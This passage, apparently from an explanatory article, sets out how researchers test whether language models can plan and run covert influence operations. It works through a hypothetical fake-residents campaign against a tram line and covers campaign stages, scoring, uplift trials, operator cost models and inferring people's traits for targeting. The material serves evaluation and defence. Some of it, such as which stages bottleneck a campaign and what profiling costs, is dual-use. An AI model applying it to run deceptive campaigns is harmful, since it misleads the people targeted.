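# Testing whether language models can plan and run influence operations

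## What is an influence operation, and what are its stages?

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a group of people believes or does while hiding who is behind it or how it works. Governments, political parties, companies and propagandists for hire all run them, and the audience may be abroad or at home. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) reported that Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Twitter had removed well over a hundred from their platforms since 2016. That count includes only operations that somebody found and made public, so the true number is probably higher.

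Much of the work in an influence operation is writing, which language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can do. Newer models can also operate software, so in principle a model could open accounts, post under invented names and read the responses. Researchers and AI companies therefore test how much of an operation a model can carry out. The conclusions a test supports depend a good deal on which part of the operation it covers and whether it measures the model's output or the audience's reaction.

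### Deception about source, identity or scale

Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation as a "covert or deceptive" attempt to sway what an audience thinks. Under this definition, the message can be true and the sender can be anyone. Operators may try to persuade people, rouse those who already agree, or draw attention away from an awkward story. A distraction can work even if nobody believes it.

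Suppose a town is about to hold a referendum on a new tram line, and a company that would lose business wants a "no" vote. The company could put up posters or buy advertisements under its own name, or send a director to argue at a public meeting. Residents might find this one-sided, but they would know who was talking and could discount it accordingly. Now suppose the company instead sets up a residents' association with no residents in it and runs forty accounts that pose as worried neighbours. Residents would then be wrong about who is behind the argument, who is making it, and how many people are making it. This would be an influence operation even if every post were accurate.

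*IO Factory* (2026), a paper on simulating influence campaigns, notes in its review of the field that research treats influence as organised campaign activity, in which the same message can matter differently depending on its source, its path, how often people see it and whether they trust the sender. An experiment in which a model writes one convincing paragraph about trams therefore tests only one part of a campaign.

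Platforms draw the line in roughly the same place, though their treatment of inflated popularity varies. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy applies regardless of the posts' content or ideology. Its current wording forbids using fake accounts and pages to deceive people about identity or origin, while earlier versions also listed the popularity of content. Meta's separate *Inauthentic Behavior* rules for advertisers still mention popularity and purpose. Facebook's *Inauthentic Behavior Report October 2020* (2020) distinguished networks that depend on fake identities from activity that mainly inflates the distribution of content, often with little attempt to hide who runs it. A shop that buys fake likes under its own name would fall into the second group, at the edge of what most people mean by an influence operation.

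Some scholars want a much wider definition. Wanless and Pamment, in *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?* (2019), reviewed the terms in use, found no common vocabulary and argued for a broad one. Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, in *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (2023), count any organised attempt to influence an audience towards a specific aim, which includes advertisers, celebrities and polio vaccination drives. They separate acceptable operations from unacceptable ones by how open the origins are, how good the information is, and what the audience is asked to do. Their example of the American government's campaign for the 2003 invasion of Iraq supports a wide definition. President Bush and three senior officials made false claims about weapons of mass destruction, or alleged ties to al-Qaeda, on at least 532 occasions. Much of the campaign was in the open, and it surely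 reached more people than most networks of fake accounts do.

The narrow definition is more useful for testing, though. Honest campaigners also research voters, divide them into groups and write different leaflets for each. A model that does these things well has shown a skill that honest and deceptive campaigns both need, and only the deceptive parts of the task distinguish the two.

### Six stages of a campaign

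An influence operation has six stages. Real operators skip some, run several at once and go back to earlier ones when something fails.

In the planning and audience research stage, the operator starts with an aim, here a majority against the tram, and learns what they can about the town. They then write a plan that sets out which voters matter, which arguments might persuade them, which channels to use and when each step is due. A tester can check the plan's facts, for example whether the model found out that the route past the school is the contested part. Judging whether the plan would work is harder, because a plausible plan is easy to write and nobody will carry it out.

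The next stage is segmentation, which means dividing the audience into groups that are likely to respond to different messages. It turns audience research into a list of groups with a reason for each, such as shopkeepers who fear months of roadworks or pensioners worried about local taxes. A tester can sometimes compare the model's list with outside evidence, such as a survey of those residents' views.

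An operation creates its accounts and personas from the plan and the list of groups. A persona is an invented identity that an account presents as a real person. In the tram case, this stage produces the forty neighbours and their association. Testers can hardly let a model run fake accounts on a real network, but they can use a simulated one to check whether each persona stays consistent and whether people or detection tools recognise it as fake. Results from one country may not apply in another. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa, points out that weak coverage of African languages leads to factual and cultural errors, which make synthetic personas easier to spot.

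The next stage is message writing and tailoring, which turns the groups, the personas and the line of argument into posts, comments, articles and replies, each fitted to a group or to one person. This stage is the easiest to observe because it produces text. Raters can score the text, and researchers can show it to real people and compare them with similar people who did not see it.

The delivery and amplification stage puts the messages in front of the town and makes them look popular. Its inputs are messages and accounts, and its output is exposure. In a simulation, the tester gets a complete log of what the model posted, where it posted, and what it did after losing an account. The tester also gets a figure for reach, but it depends on rules the tester wrote.

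In the measurement and adjustment stage, the operator uses the results so far to decide what to do next. If residents ignore the posts about cost but argue for days about the ones on construction noise, a competent operator shifts to noise. A tester can check whether the model read the engagement numbers correctly and whether it changed its next round as a result. This requires a test with several rounds rather than a single question and answer.

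### Where the stages come from

No published scheme has exactly these six stages. They condense three schemes whose purpose was to help defenders rather than testers.

A "kill chain" is a military term for the phases of an attack, from identifying a target to destroying it. Eric Hutchins, formerly of the arms maker Lockheed Martin, had already applied the idea to computer break-ins, according to an interview in The Record's *As major elections loom, Meta unveils its internal Online Operations Kill Chain*. At Meta, he and a colleague extended it to online operations in general, including scams and espionage. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) lists ten links: acquiring assets, disguising them, gathering information, coordinating and planning, testing platform defences, evading detection, indiscriminate engagement, targeted engagement, compromising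 assets, and enabling longevity. Defenders who break one link disrupt at least part of the operation. Not every operation has every link. Nimmo and Hutchins found no evidence of indiscriminate posting or hijacked accounts in PeaceData, a fake news site that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2020.

DISARM is a catalogue of techniques, each with a code so that analysts in different countries can record the same behaviour in the same way. According to the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework*, a volunteer working group began it in 2017 and launched it under another name in 2019. DISARM has four phases (plan, prepare, execute, assess), which the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Tactics* divides into 16 tactics. Debunk.org's *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)* reports 391 techniques in version 1.6.1, one of which covers AI-generated text.

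Goldstein and colleagues needed only four steps to sort possible countermeasures: somebody builds a capable model, a propagandist gets access to it, the propagandist spreads what it writes, and a reader's beliefs change. For example, a company's usage restrictions target the access step, and media literacy lessons target the belief step.

| Stage | Nimmo and Hutchins | DISARM Foundation | Goldstein and colleagues |
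|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and audience research | Gathering information; coordinating and planning | Plan strategy; plan objectives; target audience analysis | None |
| Segmentation | No separate link | Target audience analysis; microtarget | None |
| Accounts and personas | Acquiring, disguising and compromising assets | Establish assets; establish legitimacy | Part of content dissemination |
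| Message writing and tailoring | No separate link | Develop narratives; develop content | Model construction; model access |
| Delivery and amplification | Both kinds of engagement; testing defences; evading detection; enabling longevity | Seven tactics, from selecting channels to persisting after exposure | Content dissemination |
| Measurement and adjustment | None | Assess effectiveness | None (belief formation is an outcome, which the operator may or may not measure) |

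The schemes differ on where an operation starts. DISARM begins with the outcome the operator wants. Nimmo and Hutchins begin with assets because, they argue, an operator usually needs accounts before it can research anyone on social media. They leave out strategic goals because investigators can only guess at them. A tester, however, sets the goal and can read the plan, so a stage that investigators rarely see is one of the easiest to inspect.

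The frameworks also differ in which stages they include. None of the ten links in Meta's chain is dedicated to composing messages, though that is the task people most associate with language models. The last link is surviving a takedown, and none covers measuring whether the campaign worked. DISARM includes that as one of its 16 tactics. The differences are narrowing a little. In 2024 the DISARM Foundation mapped Meta's "disguising assets" link into its own catalogue.

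In a kill chain, a defender who blocks one stage hurts the operation. This reasoning does not transfer to tests of models, because a model that fails at one stage may still be useful if a person can do that stage instead. The tram company, for example, might already have plenty of accounts and want the model only for the writing. This is one reason scoring a whole campaign is awkward.

### Capability, willingness, uplift and effect

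Researchers need a different kind of test for each of four easily confused things: what a model can do, what it agrees to do, how much it helps an operator, and what effect the campaign has.

Capability is what a model can do when it tries. Most commercial models are trained to decline harmful requests, so a poor score might reflect refusal rather than a lack of skill. Developers avoid this problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version with little or none of that training. To test more than writing, they put the model in a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and an environment in which to act. Graders then score the run against a rubric, a list of criteria. For the tram campaign, the criteria might include whether the groups matched real divisions in the town and whether the model changed its approach after a bad week.

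Willingness is whether the model complies with a request, and a refusal test measures it on the public version. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports both willingness and ability for Claude models. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task in a test of autonomous influence operations. Without safeguards, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. A model may also refuse tasks it couldn't complete. On a revised version of the test in July 2026, Anthropic found that the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused, while its helpful-only version fell well short of running an operation by itself.

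Uplift is how much better, faster or more cheaply an operator works with a model than without one. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a biology trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and outside graders marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The same design would suit a tram campaign, but the result would depend heavily on who took part. An experienced political consultant might gain very little from a model that greatly helps an amateur.

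Cost is the easiest part of uplift to calculate. Suppose a person can write *h* posts an hour or review *r* machine-written ones, of which a share *p* are usable. Goldstein and colleagues show that if the model costs almost nothing to run, it saves money whenever *r*/*h* is greater than 1/*p*. So if one post in five is usable, the model saves money once a person can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Someone who can write 10 posts an hour, or review 100 of which half are usable, goes from 10 usable posts an hour to 50 by switching to review.

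None of this shows that any resident changed their vote. A campaign's effect is the difference it makes to what people believe or do, and simulated residents cannot show what that would be. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), the helpful-only model could operate a campaign on simulated platforms, but its effectiveness against real humans "has not been established". The effect of a real campaign is often unclear too. If the town voted narrowly against the tram, the company's accounts might have changed the result, or residents might have voted against the tram because of its price.

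Goldstein and colleagues regard clicks and shares as inadequate measures of influence, and the evidence they review on whether operations have an effect is mixed. One study of American Twitter users in late 2017 found that interacting with Internet Research Agency accounts had no substantial effect on political attitudes. In 2016, the same agency used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and people turned up to both. That effect is easy to trace because neither protest would have happened otherwise. When effects are harder to trace, operators' own estimates are not much help, because intelligence agencies have a history of inflating the impact of their operations for bureaucratic gain.

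## How can a test score a campaign made of many stages?

Suppose a model plans the tram campaign well and writes convincing posts, but loses most of its accounts on the second day. The model does well if a tester averages its marks across the stages, but fails if the tester judges it on whether the campaign achieved anything. Researchers can test each stage separately, run a whole campaign in a simulation and mark it against a rubric, compare people who work with and without the model, or estimate what the model would save an operator.

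| Design | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stage tests | Which parts of the work a model does well, and how often | Whether the parts work together |
| End-to-end run with a rubric | Whether a model can carry a campaign through in one particular environment | Whether it could do so elsewhere, or with a person helping |
| Uplift trial | How much a model helps one kind of person | How much it would help experts, or how much a later model would help |
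| Cost estimate | Whether a model would save an operator money, given the assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold, or whether the campaign changes any minds |

The designs can give opposite verdicts on one model, which might fail every end-to-end run and still save a human operator weeks of work.

### Multiplying the stages

Stage tests are fairly cheap, and they show where a model is weak. Combining the results is the hard part. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the tram company wants a single round of posts, so the campaign has no measurement stage. The model succeeds at planning with probability 0.95, at segmentation with 0.9, at accounts and personas with 0.6, at writing with 0.8 and at delivery with 0.9. The average is 0.83. But if the campaign needs all five stages, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of getting through is the product:

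0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.37

So a model with an average of 83% would fail nearly two times out of three.

When one stage's success rate improves, the total rises by the same ratio, so improving the weakest stage can raise the total most. Raising the success rate for accounts from 0.6 to 0.9 brings the total to about 0.55, whereas perfect planning would only bring it to 0.39. If a person took over the accounts and never failed, the total would be 0.62.

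A second attempt also helps a lot. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, a formula that *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses for agents in general. With one retry, the accounts stage succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and the overall probability rises to about 0.52. That is nearly as high as the much better model's result, so a tester who allows only one attempt may badly understate what a patient operator could achieve.

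Cyberattack tests show a similar gap between single skills and whole chains. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that test skills in isolation, but finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from about 96% to about 98% would be enough to double the completion rate in this way.

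### Where the multiplication breaks down

The calculation assumes that the stages are independent, that the campaign needs all of them, and that the model detects when it has failed and should try again. Each of these assumptions can be false in a real campaign.

If the stages aren't independent, the same five success rates are compatible with an overall success rate between 0.15 and 0.60. It is 0.15 if each failure spoils a different run, and 0.60 if the other stages fail only in runs where the accounts also fail. Failures seem likely to cluster somewhat, since a model that misunderstands the town will probably both choose the wrong groups and write the wrong messages. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when they can see their own earlier errors, and that showing them less of their history helped. This effect may be fading, since *Context Injection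 and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that it disappears when models reason at length before answering.

A tester can avoid this problem by measuring each stage only in runs where the earlier stages succeeded. The product of those rates is then exactly the overall success rate, no matter how the stages depend on each other. Giving the model an expert's list of voter groups is easier, but it probably overstates how well the model would do in later stages, because the model's own list might be only just good enough to pass.

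The assumption that a campaign needs every stage is common in cyber risk work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) treat each tactic in an attack as either a success or a failure and require the attacker to succeed at all of them. They call this a first-order approximation and give an example where it fails. An intruder who leaves identifiable traces while breaking in can still continue, but the later steps may become riskier.

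Influence campaigns fit the assumption worse than ransomware does. The tram company could skip segmentation and send everybody the same message. Partial success can also do harm. If the platform removes thirty of the forty fake neighbours, ten are still posting, and a false rumour may outlive all of them. Murray and colleagues separate a campaign from an attack for a similar reason, because one phishing campaign can reach thousands of people and each of them is a separate chance to succeed. Suppose each of the forty accounts has only a 10% chance of lasting until the vote. The chance that at least one lasts is then over 98%, provided the platform removes them independently. (It may well not, since investigators who find one account often find the network.)

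A retry helps only if the model notices that it failed. A suspended account is obvious, but residents who recognise a fake neighbour may never say so. If the model notices only half its failures at the accounts stage, one retry brings the total to 0.44 rather than 0.52. The total would be even lower if the second set of personas repeated the mistakes of the first.

### The same runs can produce very different scores

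An end-to-end run avoids the need to multiply scores from separate stages, because the model's earlier mistakes affect its later stages. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's test, describes a harness with simulated social media tools, moderation and opponents who push back. The result is still specific to the test environment. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing the attack there is weak evidence that a model could succeed against well-defended targets.

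The choice of statistic matters about as much as the environment. In AISI's first ten runs, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. One could accurately report those runs as 30% (full completions), 69% (average share of steps) or 100% (best run). With the newer version, full completions doubled and the best run stayed the same. The median run went from unfinished to finished, although four runs in ten still failed. The blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, ranged from 11 steps to 22. Comparing its best run with Mythos Preview's average would make the two models look equal.

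Model rankings can also depend on whether a test counts a single success or requires success on every run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 507 business tasks and ran each task 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks, the highest figure, but succeeded all 20 times on only 18%. Claude Opus 5 led on that stricter measure with 48%. Yet according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), papers too often rely on a single run and rarely report how many runs they used.

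The right statistic depends on how much a failure would hurt the operator. Operators can discard bad drafts, so a writing test can measure whether at least one of several attempts is good. When a model runs accounts, one slip might expose the whole network, so it matters more whether every attempt succeeds. These two measures can give very different results for the same agent. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calculates that an agent with a 70% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 34% chance of succeeding every time.

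The share of rubric criteria met has a different weakness because it depends on how many criteria the tester wrote for each stage. If 12 of 20 criteria concern the plan and the messages, a model can score 60% without posting anything. A tester can fix this by reporting a separate score for each stage, or by giving no credit for later stages until the messages have reached somebody.

### Grading by another model

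Software can directly check some criteria, such as whether a post went up or an account still exists, but it can't easily judge whether a persona is believable or a plan fits the town. A long run may contain thousands of posts, so testers often give the log and the rubric to a second language model, which judges each criterion. *IO Factory* uses model judges in its simulated campaigns and treats their verdicts as measurements from an instrument, "not ground truth".

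A model grader needs calibrating. The tester can draw a sample of good, bad and borderline runs and have at least two knowledgeable people grade it independently, without seeing the model's grades. The tester then checks whether the model agrees with the humans as closely as they agree with each other.

Raw agreement can mislead because graders sometimes agree by chance. Suppose a person and a model each pass 80% of the criteria and agree on 80% of them. Two graders who each passed 80% at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or only about 0.38. The direction of the disagreements also matters, since a grader that is too lenient about personas would hide the weakest stage in the example above. The grader may also miss the same flaws as the model it is grading. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's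 system card*, a forum critique, raises this concern about judges that closely resemble the model they assess. A grader from another developer would help somewhat.

No published study seems to compare model and human graders on influence campaigns. The nearest evidence comes from Murray and colleagues, who asked nine cybersecurity experts and a set of simulated experts to estimate how much AI helps attackers. The simulated experts came close to the humans on probabilities. On quantities, such as the number of attackers, they often gave much lower estimates of the help AI provides and were more certain of their answers. The researchers also avoided model-graded benchmarks in their risk models because they wanted a given score always to mean the same thing.

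A rubric that scores how persuasive a post seems is a poor measure of how much the post would persuade people, even if the scores match those of human graders perfectly. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, cite research showing that the two are rarely correlated. They criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on impressions of persuasiveness.

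### Trials with and without the model

Uplift trials include the human operator, who can reject bad drafts and make up for the stages the model does badly. They are also slow and expensive, and few developers had published any by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 review of seven developers listed only one, Anthropic's bioweapons trial.

Small trials can detect only huge effects. With nine people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows how much recruitment a larger trial takes. For its study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, over 7,000 people received invitations, more than 2,000 registered, and 527 usable red teams (participants who play the attacker) remained after vetting. Split evenly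 across four subjects with three groups each, that would be about 44 per group, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for biological and chemical tests, lists ways that even a large trial can go wrong. Search engines now include AI answers, so the group without a model may get AI help anyway. Participants may break the rules to win a bonus, share what they learn with friends in the other group, or put in little effort if the incentives are poor. Most of these problems would make the model look less useful than it is.

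The role-playing game in *Sword and Shield* (2025) is probably the closest thing to an uplift trial for influence operations. Non-professionals played disinformers and moderators with help from language models. They had a checklist of actions and reminders to complete them. The researchers used amateurs because real disinformers are not practically available. Murray and colleagues describe the same obstacle for cyberattacks, where nobody can run a realistic trial with a top state hacking team. A trial also measures only existing models.

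### Bottlenecks and costs

A cost estimate starts with the cost of each stage without AI. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made this kind of estimate for hacking in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the working days and expenses needed to repeat thirteen major attacks, phase by phase, without AI tools. The researchers priced the labour at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10% of the total. Building the attack tools averaged 36% of the resources, and gathering information about the target averaged 19%. They then chose model tests that cover the bottlenecks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model they tested, solved 11 of 50 challenges. It is long out of date, but the method still works.

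The bottleneck here is the stage that costs people the most, which may not be the stage where the model fails most often. Skill at a cheap stage saves little. For example, if planning takes 5% of the tram company's budget, a perfect planner can save at most 5%.

For influence operations, Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled the writing stage. Goldstein and colleagues' rule compared only the speed of writing with the speed of reviewing. Musser, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), added wages and the price of running the model. A reviewed machine-written post is cheaper than a human-written one when

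(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person writes per hour, *α* how many times faster reviewing is than writing, *IC* the cost of generating one post, and *p* the share of posts that are usable.

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from reporting on Russian operations. Musser also guessed, from studies of programmers who use AI assistants, that reviewing a post is 2 to 10 times faster than writing one. Generating a post cost between $0.0006 and $0.024. Over 10,000 random draws from these ranges, a language model broke even on average when 25% of its posts were usable (95% interval: 12% to 51%). With 75% usable, an operator would save about $3 million on ten million posts that would otherwise cost around $4.4 million. That saving is imprecise, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million, but the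 conclusion that models save money on writing is more reliable. According to CSET's plain-language account, a model with 50% usable output was cheaper than human writers in almost all the draws.

The calculation leaves out the campaign's other costs. Musser notes that maintaining many accounts often costs more than producing the content. If writing were a fifth of the tram company's budget, cutting the cost of writing by two thirds would save only 13% overall. The calculation also leaves out any improvement in the quality of the content, which would add to the benefit of using a language model.

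Musser also asked whether developers could cancel the savings by detecting misuse and closing accounts. If human writers were the only alternative, a developer would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make a model with 75% usable output not worth using. If the propagandist could switch to an open model with 70% usable output, monitoring would add at most about $740,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

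These figures date from August 2023. Changes in model prices since then have a limited effect because labour makes up most of the cost. With every input at its midpoint and 75% of output usable, a post costs about 9 cents, and it would still cost 8 cents if the model were free. In 2025, Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents for a whole persuasive conversation, or very roughly half a cent for each post's worth of text, which is within Musser's range.

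Autonomy matters much more, because it removes the human reviewer. Musser estimated that a fully automated post costs about 1 cent and a human-written one 44 cents, but thought most operators would still want a person to check the output. Models have since become far more independent, at least in related fields. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend. Anthropic judged that its 2026 models would still need substantial human direction to run an influence campaign, which suggests that some of the labour cost remains.

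Autonomous agents also use far more text than a 40-token post (a token is a word or part of a word), so the cost of running the model matters again. The most useful measure is the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. In April 2026, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* estimated that Mythos Preview cost $2,900 to $3,500 per completed network attack, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert. A month later, the newer version succeeded twice as often. At the same price per attempt, that would halve the model's cost per completed attack to between $1,450 and $1,750, which is at or below the human expert's.

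These figures leave out the cost of getting people to read the messages. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook-style adverts to get 55 people to talk to a political chatbot, or $3.68 per conversation including the cost of running the model. Across three ways of recruiting people, they estimated that the chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary video adverts. However, they assumed that chatbots keep their full experimental effect in real life and that adverts keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest guess from the 12 experts they surveyed. With the experts' median guess of 14%, the adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

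## Can language models work out whom to target?

The tram company wants its message about roadworks to reach the people who will mind them. To help, a model has to infer facts about residents from what they write, sort the residents into groups, and predict which message will persuade each group. Researchers have tested the inference many times and the prediction fairly often, but they have hardly tested the sorting, which is the core of segmentation.

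### Inferring traits from what people write

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). The researchers labelled 520 Reddit profiles by hand for eight attributes, including age, income and location, and asked nine models to guess the same attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. In one example, GPT-4 placed a commuter in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers.

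The 85.5% figure covers only the 1,066 labels the researchers were fairly sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible labels (eight attributes for each of 520 people). They also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details. So GPT-4 could find most of what a careful human reader could find, but this doesn't show how it would do on people who reveal little about themselves.

Later studies often check guesses against what people report about themselves, and their results depend heavily on the amount of text. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three profiling methods, all running on GPT-4o, on 208 Reddit users with about 450 comments each, after removing comments that gave the answer outright. The simplest method, which puts a person's whole history into one prompt, got age or sex right 92% of the time (an age range counted if it contained the real age).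 The agent-based system from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) got only 57%, mostly because it failed to finish on long histories. The 2026 paper's own method traced each guess to a median of about 3% of the person's comments. From those comments alone, a model guessed correctly 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random ones.

A single post often doesn't reveal its author's traits. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude on posts from 1,000 X users whose traits were known from a survey. Claude guessed race correctly 79% of the time, but always answering "white" would have done as well, because 79% of the users were white. It correctly identified 96% of white users, 22% of Hispanic users and 17% of Black users. Claude did modestly better than always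 giving the most common answer on gender (69% against 54%) and ideology (35% against 31%), but not on any of the other six traits.

This problem remains even with long histories, especially outside the United States. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people described themselves, and gave the rest to Llama 3.3 70B. They scored the model with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases.

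| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained classifier | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

These averages hide large errors for some groups. The model correctly identified half of the women, 53% of the Pakistanis and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Its explanations showed that it made these errors because it took technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and modern interests as a sign of youth. If the tram company relied on guesses like these, its list of residents would include no pensioners.

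Language models can infer political leaning fairly well, at least for committed American partisans. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in a Republican or a Democratic forum. Using only its most confident guesses for each person, the model told the two sides apart with an F1 of 0.80 from what they wrote on non-political subjects and 0.83 from what they wrote about politics, where chance is 0.5. On single texts it scored 0.62, slightly above the 0.58 of the best conventional classifier. But these users were all clear partisans, and a campaign usually cares more about people who haven't decided. Among 212 Indians in Zaman and Garimella's study, no source of data gave an F1 above 0.52 for voting preference.

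Personality is even harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared models' ratings of interview transcripts with the speakers' own questionnaire answers, and the highest correlation was 0.27. The ratings barely changed when the researchers repeated the test, so the models were consistent but not accurate. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 for Facebook posts. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.3 puts about 60% of people on the correct side of the average, compared with 50% by chance. An operator who wanted to send one message to anxious residents and another to calm ones would misjudge about two in five residents.

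Profiling targets is cheap. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes an agent that takes a name and an affiliation, searches the web and compiles a profile in under ten minutes for less than $3. Over 90% of the facts it compiled were correct. At that price, profiling a town of 20,000 would cost less than $60,000, and inferring traits from posts the operator already has would probably cost much less. Most of the models in these studies are one or two generations old. Newer ones should catch more of the clues in a text, but they can't infer a trait that the text doesn't reflect.

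### Predicting who will respond to what

Knowing that a resident is a pensioner helps only if the operator also knows what pensioners respond to. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested this with old debates from Debate.org, whose members had filled in profiles and recorded which side they agreed with before and after each debate. The paper proposed the task as a cheap stand-in for testing political microtargeting. Given a profile and a debate, GPT-4 correctly predicted the member's final position (for, against or undecided) 44% of the time. Crowdworkers were right 40% of the time, and random guessing would be right 33% of the time. For positions before the debate, GPT-4 was right 43% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional classifier trained on other members' answers.

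So GPT-4 matched people at a task that people do badly. The task also doesn't separate persuasion from existing opinion. If a member opposed the death penalty both before and after the debate, a model could get the answer right without being able to predict which arguments work.

Models seem better at predicting the overall result of an experiment. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research from 2024 in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of effects across many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, subjects that influence operations often exploit.

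To segment an audience, an operator needs to know how a message's effect differs between groups. If a message about taxes moves every resident by four points, there is no reason to divide them. A model can predict the average effect well without predicting the differences between groups.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) comes closest to testing this, with countries as the groups. It uses data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate interventions or were in a control group. Three models received the participants' profiles and predicted their answers. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points, about as much as those of simple regressions trained on real answers (23 to 24). But the models' estimates of the interventions' average effects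 were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

A model can predict answers well and still get effects wrong, because an effect is the difference between two averages and is usually small. Errors that hardly matter for either average can be larger than the effect itself. Accuracy on answers was also a poor guide to where the models would get effects right, since the correlation across countries between errors on answers and errors on effects was only 0.10. When Li and Ji added examples of similar respondents to the prompt, the predicted answers improved, but the predicted effects got worse in eight of nine comparisons. The models were worst at predicting actions, partly because their predictions tied actions too closely to beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 in the real data and 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's predictions.

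The three models were small and fairly old, and a prompt based on a psychological theory cut the error on effects to under 6 points, so better models may well close the gap. Training on past experiments might also help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on data from a collection of 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before the training. But Li and Ji's results give reason to doubt that better predictions of answers lead to better predictions of effects.

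### Why there is no answer key for groups

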